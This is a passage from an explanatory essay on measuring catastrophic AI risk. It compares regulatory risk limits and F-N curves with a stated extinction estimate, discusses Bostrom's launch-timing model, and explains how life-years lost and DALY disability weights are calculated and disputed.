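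Another objection is that natural risks may already exceed these limits. Kent puts the chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth at 10⁻⁸ a year. If such an impact killed everyone, the risk would be about 8,000 times the extended British limit and 10 million times Kent's own limit. Some people therefore argue that an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural ones. But risks add up, and a hundred activities that were each as risky as the asteroid would together be a hundred times as risky.

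Asteroid researchers use craters and telescope surveys to estimate how often objects of each size strike the Earth, which gives them a curve much like an F-N curve. In 1994, Clark Chapman and David Morrison estimated a one in 10,000 chance per century of an impact by an object about 2 kilometres across, enough to kill a large fraction of humanity. Astronomers have since found most of the large asteroids that pass near the Earth and calculated their orbits, which has lowered the estimated risk for the coming century. AI researchers can't estimate the risk of a disaster in the same way, because no comparable survey can list the ways an AI system might cause one.

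### How to divide a limit among AI models

Most existing limits apply to one site at a time. The Bureau of Reclamation assesses each dam separately, even if two dammed rivers meet at the same city and the people there face the risk from both. With AI, nearly everyone is in the position of those people, because a disaster caused by any one model could reach them.

A limit for each model does little to control the total risk. If a regulator allowed each model a one-in-a-million chance a year of causing a disaster with a million deaths, 200 models with no shared causes of disaster would bring the total to one in 5,000 a year, or about 2% over a century. A company could also double its allowance by releasing two models. A limit for each company removes that incentive, but the total still rises with the number of companies, and the limit is hard to apply to a model that anyone can download and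 modify. Only a worldwide limit controls the total, which somebody then has to divide up.

The Dutch formula for dividing a national limit uses N_A, the number of independent sites, but copies of one model can fail together. If failures at any two sites have a correlation of ρ, from 0 for independent failures to 1 for failures that always happen together, the rule for the variance of a sum replaces N_A with

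N_A × (1 + (N_A − 1) × ρ)

With 1,000 sites and no correlation, this is 1,000, as before. With a correlation of only 0.01 it is about 11,000, so the limit for each site has to be 11 times stricter. Different companies' models may be correlated too, if they have similar training data or if the same trick gets past all their safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) includes simultaneous failures of several advanced models in its definition of intolerable risk. But it is hard to see how anyone could measure the correlation between disasters that have never happened.

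Expected deaths are easier to divide among models because they add up the same way whether or not failures are correlated. If a regulator allowed 100 expected deaths a year from 50 models, each model could be allowed two. Correlation would still affect how many people die at once, so the regulator should separately look at the worst failure that several models could share.

Even expected deaths are hard to assign when models are interchangeable. Suppose an attacker could use either of two companies' models to make a weapon. Withdrawing only one model would prevent no deaths, since the attacker would use the other. If each company is responsible only for the deaths its model adds, neither is assigned any, even if the attack happens. A regulator has to estimate the risk from both models together and then divide it between the companies by some rule, such as an equal split.

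The period a limit covers also matters. A limit per release is ten times looser than the same limit per year if a company releases ten models a year. If thieves copy a model, the risk continues after the company withdraws it.

### A stated risk of about 1% a year

*AISN #81*, a September 2026 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. A 10% chance over ten years averages about 1% a year, but Hubinger considers current models low-risk, which suggests he places most of the danger in later years.

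A 1% yearly chance of extinction means 82 million expected deaths a year, more than now occur each year from all causes. The table compares this estimate with the limits above. Most of the limits apply to a single site, while the estimate covers all AI, but dividing it equally among 100 models would remove only two zeros from the last column.

| Limit | Highest yearly chance of killing everyone | How many times 1% exceeds it |
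|---|---|---|
| Individual risk limit for the public in British and US safety rules | 10⁻⁴ | 100 |
| Flat part of the US dam guidelines | 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 |
| Hong Kong's limit above 1,000 deaths | 10⁻⁹ | 10 million |
| British line, extended | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² | 8 billion |
| Kent's limit, counting only people now alive | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10 trillion |
| Dutch line, extended | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | 7 × 10²⁰ |

Some people conclude that the risk is plainly intolerable. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post, collects safety targets from many industries. For example, nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of severe damage to a reactor core below about one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 a year. The post argues that many people are too comfortable with extinction risks far above the limits that protect individual lives. Its targets can't be ranked on one scale, because they are variously set per hour, per year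 or per lifetime, and some concern a failed part rather than a death. But a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone is so far above the yearly targets that these differences hardly matter.

Others would answer that these limits have no authority over AI. HSE warned that its point might not be valid even for a burst dam, and no legislature has voted on a limit for extinction. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that a society should set its risk limits through democratic deliberation, not leave them to AI developers, and regards talk of "existential" risk as speculative. A personal estimate is also very different from a frequency based on failure records. Raman and colleagues note that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line.

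The objection is right about the extended F-N lines, because their values at 8.2 billion deaths come from a slope that regulators chose for chemical plants, and a factor of 8 billion sounds more precise than it is. But the objection doesn't apply to the limit on individual risk, which needs no extension. If everyone dies, each person's chance of dying equals the chance of the event, so a 1% yearly risk of extinction is a 1% yearly risk for each person. FERC considers a yearly risk of one in 10,000 unacceptable for the person most at risk from a dam, except in extraordinary circumstances. According to the Bureau of Reclamation, the average American's chance of dying from any cause was about 0.9% in 2019, so Hubinger's estimate would roughly double it.

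Khlaaf and Myers West want AI to meet established safety limits. One of the precedents they cite is the engineer Chauncey Starr's recommended upper limit for nuclear power, which is the same figure of one death a year per 10,000 people. The two sides therefore disagree much more about whether the estimate is credible than about whether a risk of that size would be acceptable.

Hubinger's estimate could be wrong by a large factor, but it would have to be about a hundred times too high for the risk to fall to one in 10,000 a year. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the related point that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The worry that anyone could block any activity by inventing a terrible enough outcome with a tiny probability therefore doesn't apply here, whatever its merits in general.

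Large benefits might still justify a high risk. FERC can tolerate a dam that exceeds its risk limit because of the dam's special benefits to society, but it intends this exception for dams that are very unlikely to fail and already have state-of-the-practice protection. Even an AI system that prevented all other deaths in the United States would lower the average yearly risk by only 0.9 percentage points, slightly less than the 1% it added. The benefit could continue long after the dangerous decade, though. Someone who expected that might accept the gamble for themselves, but that would not give them the right to accept it for everyone else.

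For disasters that kill millions but not everyone, a regulator needs a limit on expected deaths as well as on individual risk. A disaster that kills a million people could happen in four years out of five before the average person's risk from it reached one in 10,000 a year.

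## Counting deaths or counting years of life lost

Expected deaths and F-N curves count a student of 20 and a great-grandmother of 85 as one death each. Health economists instead count the years that each could otherwise have expected to live:

life-years lost = Σ (deaths at each age × years remaining at that age)

The remaining years come from a reference life table, which lists how much longer people of each age can expect to live. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the health lost to diseases and injuries worldwide, applies this formula in *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (Madden, 2026) gives values from the study's table, in which a 15-year-old has about 74 years left, a 20-year-old 69, a 65-year-old 26, a 75-year-old 17 and an 85-year-old 10.

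Suppose a power failure during a heatwave kills 1,000 people, and a fire at a youth festival kills another 1,000.

| Age at death | Years left | Deaths in power failure | Life-years lost | Deaths in fire | Life-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 74 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 37,000 |
| 20 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 27,600 |
| 65 | 26 | 200 | 5,200 | 100 | 2,600 |
| 75 | 17 | 300 | 5,100 | 0 | 0 |
| 85 | 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
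| Total | | 1,000 | 15,300 | 1,000 | 67,200 |

If the two disasters were equally frequent, they would have identical F-N curves. In life-years the fire is 4.4 times worse.

Years of life lost measure how much longer people could have expected to live at the age they died. A common mistake is to subtract the age at death from life expectancy at birth. In a country where that is 80, the death of an 85-year-old would count as minus five years. Life expectancy at birth is an average that includes people who die young, so someone who has reached 85 can still expect to live more years.

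### Which life table to use

The Global Burden of Disease study's life table combines the lowest death rates observed at each age in any country, so people in real countries have fewer years left than it shows. Its advantage is that a death at 20 counts the same everywhere. According to *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the study had separate tables for men and women before 2010.

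Analysts deciding whether a health programme is worth its cost often use the country's own life table, because they want to know how many years the programme would actually add. If a 20-year-old in a poor country has 50 years left by the national table, her death counts as 50 life-years lost instead of the 69 in an ideal table. Using the national table is harmless when a ministry compares two programmes for the same population. In a comparison between countries, it makes deaths in poor countries look less serious because people there already die young. AI harms can cross borders, so an ideal table suits them better, although it overstates how many years preventing a death would add.

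Some studies use a fixed age instead of a life table. *Premature mortality attributable to COVID-19* counts only the years lost before age 80, so deaths after that age add nothing to the total. It estimates 4.2 million years lost from 443,000 deaths in 17 countries up to August 2020, or 9.5 years per death. Pifarré i Arolas, Acosta and colleagues (2021), in *Years of life lost to COVID-19 in 81 countries*, used national life tables and found 16 years lost per death. The countries and dates also differ, but the cut-off at 80 probably explains much of the gap.

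Older studies also gave less weight to years lived in childhood and old age, and they discounted future years, usually by 3% a year. At that discount rate, a death at 20 counts 3.4 times as much as a death at 85, compared with about seven times without discounting. Turner and colleagues note that the Global Burden of Disease study dropped both adjustments in 2010, though many cost-effectiveness studies still discount.

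### The 1918 influenza and COVID-19

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed about 50 million people, 675,000 of them in the United States, according to *Comparison of Estimated Excess Deaths in New York City* (Faust, Lin and del Rio, 2020). *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* (Viboud, Miller and colleagues, 2010) gives a median age at death of 27. Its estimates imply that the US lost roughly 60 million life-years, scaled to the population of 2000.

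People who died of COVID-19 were much older than those who died in 1918. Pifarré i Arolas and colleagues counted 1.28 million deaths up to January 2021, at an average age of 72.9, and 20.5 million life-years lost, or about 16 years per death. A typical death in 1918, at age 27, counts for almost four times as much, because a 27-year-old has roughly 60 years left in the modern reference table.

*On the impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic on mortality* averages the years of life lost over everyone in a country, including survivors, and finds the average about 30 times greater in 1918 than in 2020. In Spain, the 1918 average was about 135 days for men and 142 for women. In Finland, it was 246 days for men and 42 for women, a gap probably due more to that year's civil war than to influenza.

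The COVID-19 total could be too low or too high. For 19 countries with weekly death records, Pifarré i Arolas and colleagues also estimated how many more people had died than in a normal year. Their estimates suggested that official COVID-19 deaths understated life-years lost by a factor of three on average. But the total could be too high because many victims were already ill and probably had fewer years left than other people their age.

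Counting life-years lost instead of deaths hardly affects comparisons between countries in the same pandemic. Madden ranked countries by excess deaths and by life-years lost, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. The choice matters more when comparing outbreaks that kill people of different ages. *Comparing Pandemic to Seasonal Influenza Mortality* attributes 612 deaths in the Netherlands to the 2009 influenza pandemic, against 1,956 in an average influenza season. The life-years lost were much closer, at 15,845 and 17,908. Critics accused the World Health Organization of overreacting to the 2009 pandemic, a charge that looks much more reasonable when judged by deaths than by life-years.

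### The "senior death discount"

Those who prefer to count life-years argue that a safety measure can only postpone a death, and that postponing it by 69 years does more good than postponing it by ten. Those who prefer to count deaths reply that people have equal worth, and that an 85-year-old who is killed loses all the life she had left, just as a 20-year-old does.

In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried a mild version of age adjustment in its analysis of Clear Skies, a plan to cut air pollution from power plants. According to Reason's *Cost of Living* (2003), the EPA valued the life of a person over 70 at $2.3 million and a younger person's at $3.7 million. The Cato Institute's *What Are 750,000 Senior Covid Deaths Worth* gives the age as 65 and the discount as 37%. Older people protested at public hearings against what critics called the "senior death discount", and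 the EPA abandoned the adjustment that May.

A full count of life-years would have gone much further, because a 75-year-old has only a quarter as many years left as a 20-year-old. The protest shows that a regulator who adopts life-years should expect opposition, but it doesn't settle the ethical question, since most of the protesters belonged to the group that stood to lose. The choice between counting deaths and counting life-years matters a great deal because preventing deaths accounts for most of the benefit of many regulations (Herz-Roiphe, 2010).

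### Pricing a life or a year

Economists also disagree about whether to value deaths or life-years. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,100 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $11 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and the Cato Institute cites a US average of about $11 million. An analyst can divide that value by the years an average person has left to get the value of a life-year, which is $275,000 if 40 years are left. By this method, preventing a death at 85 is worth $2.75 million, and preventing one at 20 is worth $19 million.

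Sunstein (2004), in *Lives, Life-Years, and Willingness to Pay*, urged the US government to count life-years. He argued that this does not discriminate unfairly against the old, because every old person was once young and benefited from the same rule then.

The main difficulty with counting years of life lost is that people don't value their own safety in proportion to the years they have left, so a single price per life-year can't match their preferences. In US and Canadian surveys, One Health Trust (2010) found only weak evidence that willingness to pay falls with age, and only after 70. People with cancer or chronic heart or lung disease would pay at least as much as healthy people. If a 65-year-old and a 20-year-old would both pay at a rate of $11 million per death prevented, a year is worth about $423,000 to the first and $159,000 to the second. Hammitt and Tunçel (2023), in *Monetary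 values of increasing life expectancy*, also found that the amount people would pay depends on when the risk is reduced as well as on how much life they gain.

However, willingness to pay is a doubtful guide to what a life is worth. An old person may pay generously because they can't use their savings after death, and a poor person may pay little because they need the money for rent. US agencies already use the same value for rich and poor people. Sunstein (2023) reports in *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* that defenders of this practice say it respects people as equals. Sunstein's argument about age would not justify a lower value for the poor, because everyone who lives long enough becomes old, while many people are never poor.

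### Harm, fairness and wrongdoing

In "Good, Fairness and QALYs" (1988), the philosopher John Broome argued that adding up years of healthy life can at best measure how much good a treatment does, not whether it is fair. The public argument treats these two questions as one. His book *Weighing Lives* (2004) compares whole lives, so the harm of a death is the difference between the life a person had and the longer one they would have had. This supports life-years as a rough measure of harm, but one can still object that using them to decide whom to protect is unfair.

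In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan argues that the loss of future years matters less when a person has weaker psychological ties to the self who would have lived them. Counting life-years makes a newborn's death worse than a 20-year-old's, because the newborn loses more years, nearly 90. On McMahan's account, the newborn's death is the smaller misfortune because a newborn has no plans and will remember nothing of the present.

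McMahan also distinguishes how bad a death is for the victim from how wrong it is to kill. He holds that killing one person is as wrong as killing another, whatever their ages. This is a good reason to keep a count of deaths from AI. A health ministry mostly chooses which natural deaths to postpone, but a developer whose careless release kills someone has wronged that person, and the victim's old age is no defence.

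### When the choice changes the ranking of AI risks

If AI disasters kill people regardless of age, ranking them by deaths or by life-years lost gives the same order. If the victims would have lived another 40 years on average, a disaster that kills 1 million people results in the loss of 40 million life-years, and one that kills 2 million results in the loss of 80 million.

Counting years of life lost instead of deaths can change which of two harms ranks as worse when the victims differ in age. A blackout that kills 2,000 people aged 85 causes the loss of 20,000 life-years, while a faulty medical model that kills 400 children aged 15 causes the loss of 29,600. For an engineered outbreak, an analyst would need to know whether the disease mostly kills the young, as the 1918 flu did, or the old, as COVID-19 did.

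Age makes only a limited difference, though. In the reference table, a 15-year-old has about ten times as many years left as a 90-year-old, so counting years of life lost instead of deaths can shift the comparison between two groups of those ages by a factor of ten at most. Estimates of how often a disaster will happen can easily be wrong by more than that, as in the ammonia exercise.

Illness can make a larger difference. Suppose the 400 hospital patients killed by a shared model's faulty update were all 75. The reference table gives a loss of 6,800 life-years, but if each patient was so ill that they had only a year to live, the loss was 400. The lower figure is the better estimate of time lost, but a regulator who relied on it alone would give developers little reason to protect very sick people, who are among those most exposed to mistakes by medical AI. The simplest remedy is to publish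 expected deaths by age group, with a note on the victims' health, so that readers can calculate either total.

Neither unit includes people who have not been born. If analysts add them, extinction counts as far worse than a disaster that kills 99% of humanity, although the two death tolls differ by only 1% of the living population. Adding them also changes the estimated harm of smaller disasters, because a 20-year-old who dies might have had children later, unlike an 85-year-old.

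### Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk

Expected deaths in a given year can account for lives that AI saves, but not for how long those people go on to live. Life-years account for both. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses life-years to ask when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considers only people alive today and assumes they have 40 years left on average. In his model, a failed launch kills everyone immediately, while after a successful one, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives them about 1,400 more years on average.

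With a probability x of failure, launching now gives more life-years than never launching if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97%. Even at 90%, people could expect to live another 140 years on average. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%. With the same 20-year gain, it would be 67% for an 85-year-old with ten years left and 22% for a 20-year-old with 69 years left. Discounting matters almost as much. With 1,400 years and a discount rate of 3% a year, Bostrom's equations give a break-even risk of about 44%.

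The simple model also assumes that people would accept any gamble that raised the average number of years they had left. Bostrom concedes that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and Turner and colleagues report that studies consistently find people don't judge gambles with survival by the average alone. A later version of Bostrom's model gives extra years less value the longer a life already is. This lengthens most of the recommended delays, but usually not by much.

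A choice between now and never is unrealistic, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. Without discounting, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of disaster if the launch happens today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months when the risk starts at 20% and about nine years when it starts at 50%. Waiting does harm in this model because about 170,000 people die every day, and they would miss the benefits.

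Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore favours moving quickly until such a system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before full release. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Most of the criticism concerns what Bostrom left out. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to the exclusion of future generations, whose importance Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish. In the comments on an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tells one critic that he doesn't endorse the focus on existing people as the whole truth, but thinks it could be part of a sound view. Another reader points out that, by the same reasoning, every past generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. In that exchange,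 Bostrom argues that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. The reader answers that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis of the same trade-off, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher one. A developer who counted only the life-years of people now alive would therefore tend to launch earlier than anyone who also cares about later generations would want.

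Häggström also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand years of life. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

A total of life-years also does not depend on who receives them. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can represent the share of humanity that a launch kills. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. The survivors would have about 344 billion life-years, more than the 328 billion for all 8.2 billion people without the launch. The launch would be a small improvement by this measure, although it would kill nearly 8 billion people.

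## How disability weights are measured

A count of life-years lost leaves out everyone who survives. Survivors of an outbreak may spend a week in bed or ten years on dialysis, and a medical model that gives bad advice may injure far more patients than it kills. The DALY adds their ill health to the life-years lost:

DALYs = life-years lost + (cases × duration in years × disability weight)

Suppose an attacker uses an AI model to shut off disinfection at a waterworks, and bacteria in the water give 10,000 people moderate diarrhoea for a week. Twenty of them also develop kidney failure and need dialysis for ten years, and five people aged 75 die.

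| Harm | Calculation | DALYs |
|---|---|---|
| Diarrhoea | 10,000 × 7/365 × 0.188 | 36 |
| Kidney failure | 20 × 10 × 0.571 | 114 |
| Deaths | 5 × 17 | 85 |
| Total | | 235 |

The 20 people on dialysis account for almost half of the total, but an F-N curve would include only the five deaths.

The Global Burden of Disease study instead multiplies the number of people living with a condition in a given year by its disability weight, so the dialysis patients would add about 11 DALYs in each of the ten years. This method suits a yearly survey of the world's health. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025) reports a global total of 2.80 billion DALYs for 2023. The formula above is better for a single event because it assigns all ten years to the attack that caused them.

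Doctors can count cases and time how long they last. Disability weights are harder to measure because they are judgements about how bad a condition is, such as the weight of 0.571 for dialysis.

### Panels of experts

For the original study, which the World Bank commissioned, researchers defined six classes of disability by how far each limited activities such as work and education. A panel of public health experts then gave each class a weight, as Turner and colleagues describe. For the 1996 revision, ten health experts judged 483 health states, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* reports that they assessed 22 conditions with a method called the person trade-off and placed the rest by analogy, and that most of the panel came from rich countries.

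In one version of the person trade-off, a panel member chooses between giving an extra year of life to 1,000 healthy people and giving it to some larger number of blind people. If the two options seem equally good at 2,500 blind people, the weight for blindness is

1 − 1,000/2,500 = 0.6

The other version compares the extra year of life for 1,000 healthy people with curing some number of blind people for a year. A weight of 0.6 for blindness implies that curing about 1,667 people (1,000/0.6) is as good as giving the 1,000 healthy people their extra year.

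The panel had to revise its answers until both versions gave the same weight. Arnesen and Nord (1999) objected in *The value of DALY life* that the two versions ask about different things, so forcing the answers to agree produces weights that are artefacts of the procedure. This is a good objection, because a person can reasonably believe that a blind stranger's life is just as worth saving as a sighted stranger's, which gives blindness a weight of 0 in the first version. The same person can also believe that curing blindness does a lot of good, which gives it a weight well above 0 in the second.

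### Which of these two people is healthier?

Salomon, Vos and colleagues replaced the panel with the general public and asked a much simpler question in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012). Respondents read short, everyday descriptions of two people with different conditions and said who was healthier. Interviewers presented 15 pairs to each of 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States. Another 16,328 people, from 167 countries, took part online. The answers covered 220 health states.

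*Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) added 30,660 survey respondents from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, bringing the total to about 61,000 respondents and 235 health states.

Nobody in these surveys names a weight for a condition. The researchers infer the weights from how much people disagree. If two conditions are about equally bad, respondents split evenly, and if one is far worse, nearly everyone gives the same answer. The statistical model is

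P(A judged healthier than B) = Φ(h_A − h_B)

Here h is a condition's position on a scale of health, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance on that scale into a proportion of respondents. A distance of 0 gives 50%, 0.5 gives 69% and 1 gives 84%. So if 69% of people think A is healthier than B, and 69% think B is healthier than C, the model predicts that 84% will think A is healthier than C. The 2010 surveys produced 379,492 answers, enough to place every condition on the same scale even though each person saw only a few.

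#### Fixing the two ends of the scale

The line shows that blindness is worse than mild anaemia, but not how either compares with death. One version of the web survey therefore asked people, for 30 of the health states, to compare a programme that saves lives with one that prevents illness. If respondents split evenly between preventing 1,000 deaths and preventing 5,000 cases of a lifelong illness, the illness has a weight of 1,000/5,000, or 0.2.

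To convert the whole line to weights, the researchers fitted a linear relationship between the 30 conditions' positions h and the logits of their weights, ln(w/(1 − w)). On this scale, a condition halfway between two others with weights of 0.1 and 0.5 has a weight of about 0.25, rather than their average, 0.3. The logit also keeps every weight between 0 and 1, so no condition can be rated worse than death, even if some respondents believe some are.

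This conversion is the weakest step. The household surveys did not include the question about programmes. The European survey did, but so many people seemed to answer it at random that the researchers discarded the results. The conversion for the 2013 weights therefore still depends on the volunteers who took the 2010 web survey, 93% of whom had higher education. This makes the weights more reliable for comparing two illnesses than for comparing an illness with a death, which people who rank AI risks will often need to do.

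### Weights from mild to severe

The 2021 round of the study used the same surveys, according to *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, and the 2023 round closely followed the 2021 methods. The table gives a range of weights from the 2015 paper. Its last column shows how many people would have to live with each condition for a year to add up to one DALY.

| Health state | Weight | 95% uncertainty interval | People per DALY |
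|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly impaired distance vision | 0.003 | 0.001–0.007 | 333 |
| Mild anxiety disorder | 0.030 | 0.018–0.046 | 33 |
| Moderate anxiety disorder | 0.133 | 0.091–0.186 | 7.5 |
| Blindness | 0.187 | 0.124–0.260 | 5.3 |
| Moderate depression | 0.396 | 0.267–0.531 | 2.5 |
| Kidney failure, on dialysis | 0.571 | 0.398–0.725 | 1.8 |
| Acute schizophrenia | 0.778 | 0.606–0.900 | 1.3 |

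The median weight is 0.128, and a quarter of the weights are below 0.04. Even small weights can produce large totals for products with many users. If a chatbot gave 100 million people a mild anxiety disorder for a year, the total would be 3 million DALYs, as many as from the deaths of about 43,000 people aged 20. The uncertainty interval for the anxiety weight gives a range of 1.8 million to 4.6 million DALYs, which doesn't include uncertainty about whether the chatbot caused the anxiety.

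Some people have several conditions at once. IHME's *Global Burden of Disease Study 2021 (GBD 2021) Disability Weights*, from the institute that coordinates the study, lists 440 health states, including combined ones. Adding the weights could give a total above 1, so the usual rule multiplies what is left of a person's health. For someone who is both blind and completely deaf, the combined weight is

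1 − (1 − 0.187) × (1 − 0.215) = 0.36

Adding the weights for blindness and deafness would give 0.40. An analyst who separately lists the people blinded and the people deafened by an AI accident will therefore slightly overstate the harm to anyone on both lists.

### How well countries agree

In the 2010 surveys, people in very different societies largely agreed about disability, contrary to what critics had expected. Each country's results correlated at 0.9 or more with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. Answers from Tanzania, where 35% of respondents had no schooling, correlated at 0.89 with those from the web survey.

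A high correlation can still hide large differences in individual weights. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* (Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 37,318 people in Japan. The resulting weights correlated well with the global ones, but 55 of 226 differed by more than a factor of two. *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar survey in a poor part of Cape Town, which also produced weights significantly different from the global set. The household surveys included no questions about life-saving programmes, so they provide no evidence that countries agree on how illness compares with death.

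Individual answers are noisy. Of 7,810 people who saw the same pair twice in one questionnaire, 71% gave the same answer both times. Random answers would have matched 50% of the time. Averaging over thousands of people removes most of that noise, but not a mistake that everyone makes because the description misled them.

### Weights that moved when the wording did

In the 2010 weights, complete hearing loss scored 0.033, slightly less than a tension headache at 0.040. The description had left out the social effects of deafness. For the 2013 round, the researchers added difficulty communicating with and relating to other people, and the weight rose to 0.215. The weight for a treated spinal injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296 after they added incontinence to its description. If an accident left 1,000 people completely deaf for 40 years, the 2010 weight would give 1,320 DALYs and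 the 2013 weight 8,600.

Other weights changed when the public replaced the experts. Blindness fell from 0.60 to about 0.20 and infertility from 0.18 to 0.01, while acute back pain rose from 0.06 to 0.27. Salomon and colleagues suggest that blindness fell partly because the new question was only about health, while the old panels had not clearly separated health from general wellbeing.

The weight for drug dependence also rose, from 0.25 for all illicit drugs to 0.64 for opioids. The researchers suspect that moral disapproval influenced the answers, because the descriptions named drug use as the cause of the symptoms. They had avoided naming causes for other conditions. A description that blamed an injury on AI could skew the answers in the same way.

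Most weights hardly changed between the 2010 and 2013 rounds, and the two sets have a correlation of 0.992. But an analyst who needs the weight for one kind of AI harm can't rely on this overall agreement, and should read the description behind that weight.

### Discounting and age weights

With the 3% discount rate of the 1990s DALY, a year of health t years from now counted as e^(−0.03t) of a year today. Over L years this adds up to

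(1 − e^(−0.03L)) / 0.03

A death at 20, with 69 years left, then counted as 29 years.

Researchers also multiplied each year lived at age x by an age weight:

age weight = 0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x)

The age weight is about 0.7 at age 5, peaks at 1.5 at age 25 and falls back to 0.7 at age 70. Christopher Murray, who designed the DALY, defended the age weights by arguing that children and old people depend on adults in the middle of life, so illness in those years also harms the people who depend on the patient.

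The main argument for discounting future health was that a ministry would otherwise never treat anyone. If a cure in 20 years counts as much as a cure today, the ministry can always do more good by investing its money and paying for more cures later. Economists also already discounted costs and wanted to treat health the same way.

Anand and Hanson (1997), in *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, found the implications of both discounting and age-weighting unacceptable. A year of pain does not seem less bad because it happens in 2060 or because the person in pain is 70. By the time the Global Burden of Disease study dropped both adjustments, its researchers had decided that the DALY should measure only lost health. A person's usefulness to others and the timing of a benefit are not facts about that person's health.

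The budget argument still has some merit for a ministry deciding when to spend, and the ministry can apply a discount rate as a separate, visible step. For AI harm, the choice of rate could determine the whole result, because at 3% a year a catastrophe in 100 years counts for only 5% as much as the same catastrophe today.

### Healthy people judging illnesses they have never had

Most people who compared blindness with back pain had never been blind, so they may have imagined the frightening first weeks of blindness rather than the ordinary years that follow. In *The disability paradox* (1999), Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and more than half of those with serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent.

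One reply is that patients aren't ideal judges either. They know their own condition but not the others they would have to compare it with, and people who have adapted to a chronic condition may understate how much health they have lost. Salomon and colleagues also mention the democratic argument that weights guiding public policy should reflect the public's views.

Disability weights can also be based on patients' descriptions of their own health. Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort*, calculated weights for injuries from 29,770 injured people's answers to a standard questionnaire on matters such as pain and mobility. Dipnall, Rivara and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric disability weights following injury based on patient-reported data*, extended the approach to children. Using patients' reports avoids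 relying on healthy people to judge what an injury involves. Healthy people still influence the weights, though, because the formulas that turn such answers into a score usually come from surveys of the general public.

The short descriptions also leave out a person's surroundings. Someone who can't walk has a very different life in a city with ramps and a fitted wheelchair than in a village with neither, but both cases have the same weight. Salomon and colleagues reply that a weight measures loss of health, not loss of wellbeing, and that the same loss of health can do more damage to someone without insurance. Their reply is consistent, but it is also a concession that DALYs leave out part of the harm. If a faulty medical model causes the same injuries in rich and poor countries, the DALYs will be equal even though the victims in poor countries are probably worse off.

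### Do the weights devalue disabled people?

Arnesen and Nord's most serious criticism was that the DALY presupposed that disabled people's lives have less value. The 1996 panel did make that kind of judgment when it weighed the lives of healthy people against those of blind people. Respondents to the newer surveys judge only who is healthier, which doesn't imply that the less healthy person's life has less value.

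Some disability scholars, including the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes in *The Minority Body* (2016), argue that physical disability is a way of being different and does not by itself make a person worse off. If they are right, much of what disability weights measure comes from other people's prejudice and from badly designed buildings. The argument is more plausible for deafness than for chronic pain, and the weights cover both.

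With the newer question, DALYs still count extending a disabled person's life as a smaller benefit than extending the life of someone without a disability. Suppose a hospital can give ten more years of life to either a woman with a treated spinal injury or a woman without one. The injury's weight is 0.296, so the first woman would live those years with about 3 DALYs of disability. Saving her would avert a net 7 DALYs, and saving the other woman would avert 10. A ministry that wanted to minimize total DALYs would therefore save the woman without the injury and let the disabled woman die.

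A lower weight would shrink the gap, but a weight of zero would imply that preventing spinal injuries does no good. Esposito and Hassoun propose a different measure, which gives every year of life a fixed value and adds a variable amount for health. This measure can give extending life priority over relieving disability, but if that priority is strict, no number of people blinded by an accident could outweigh one death.

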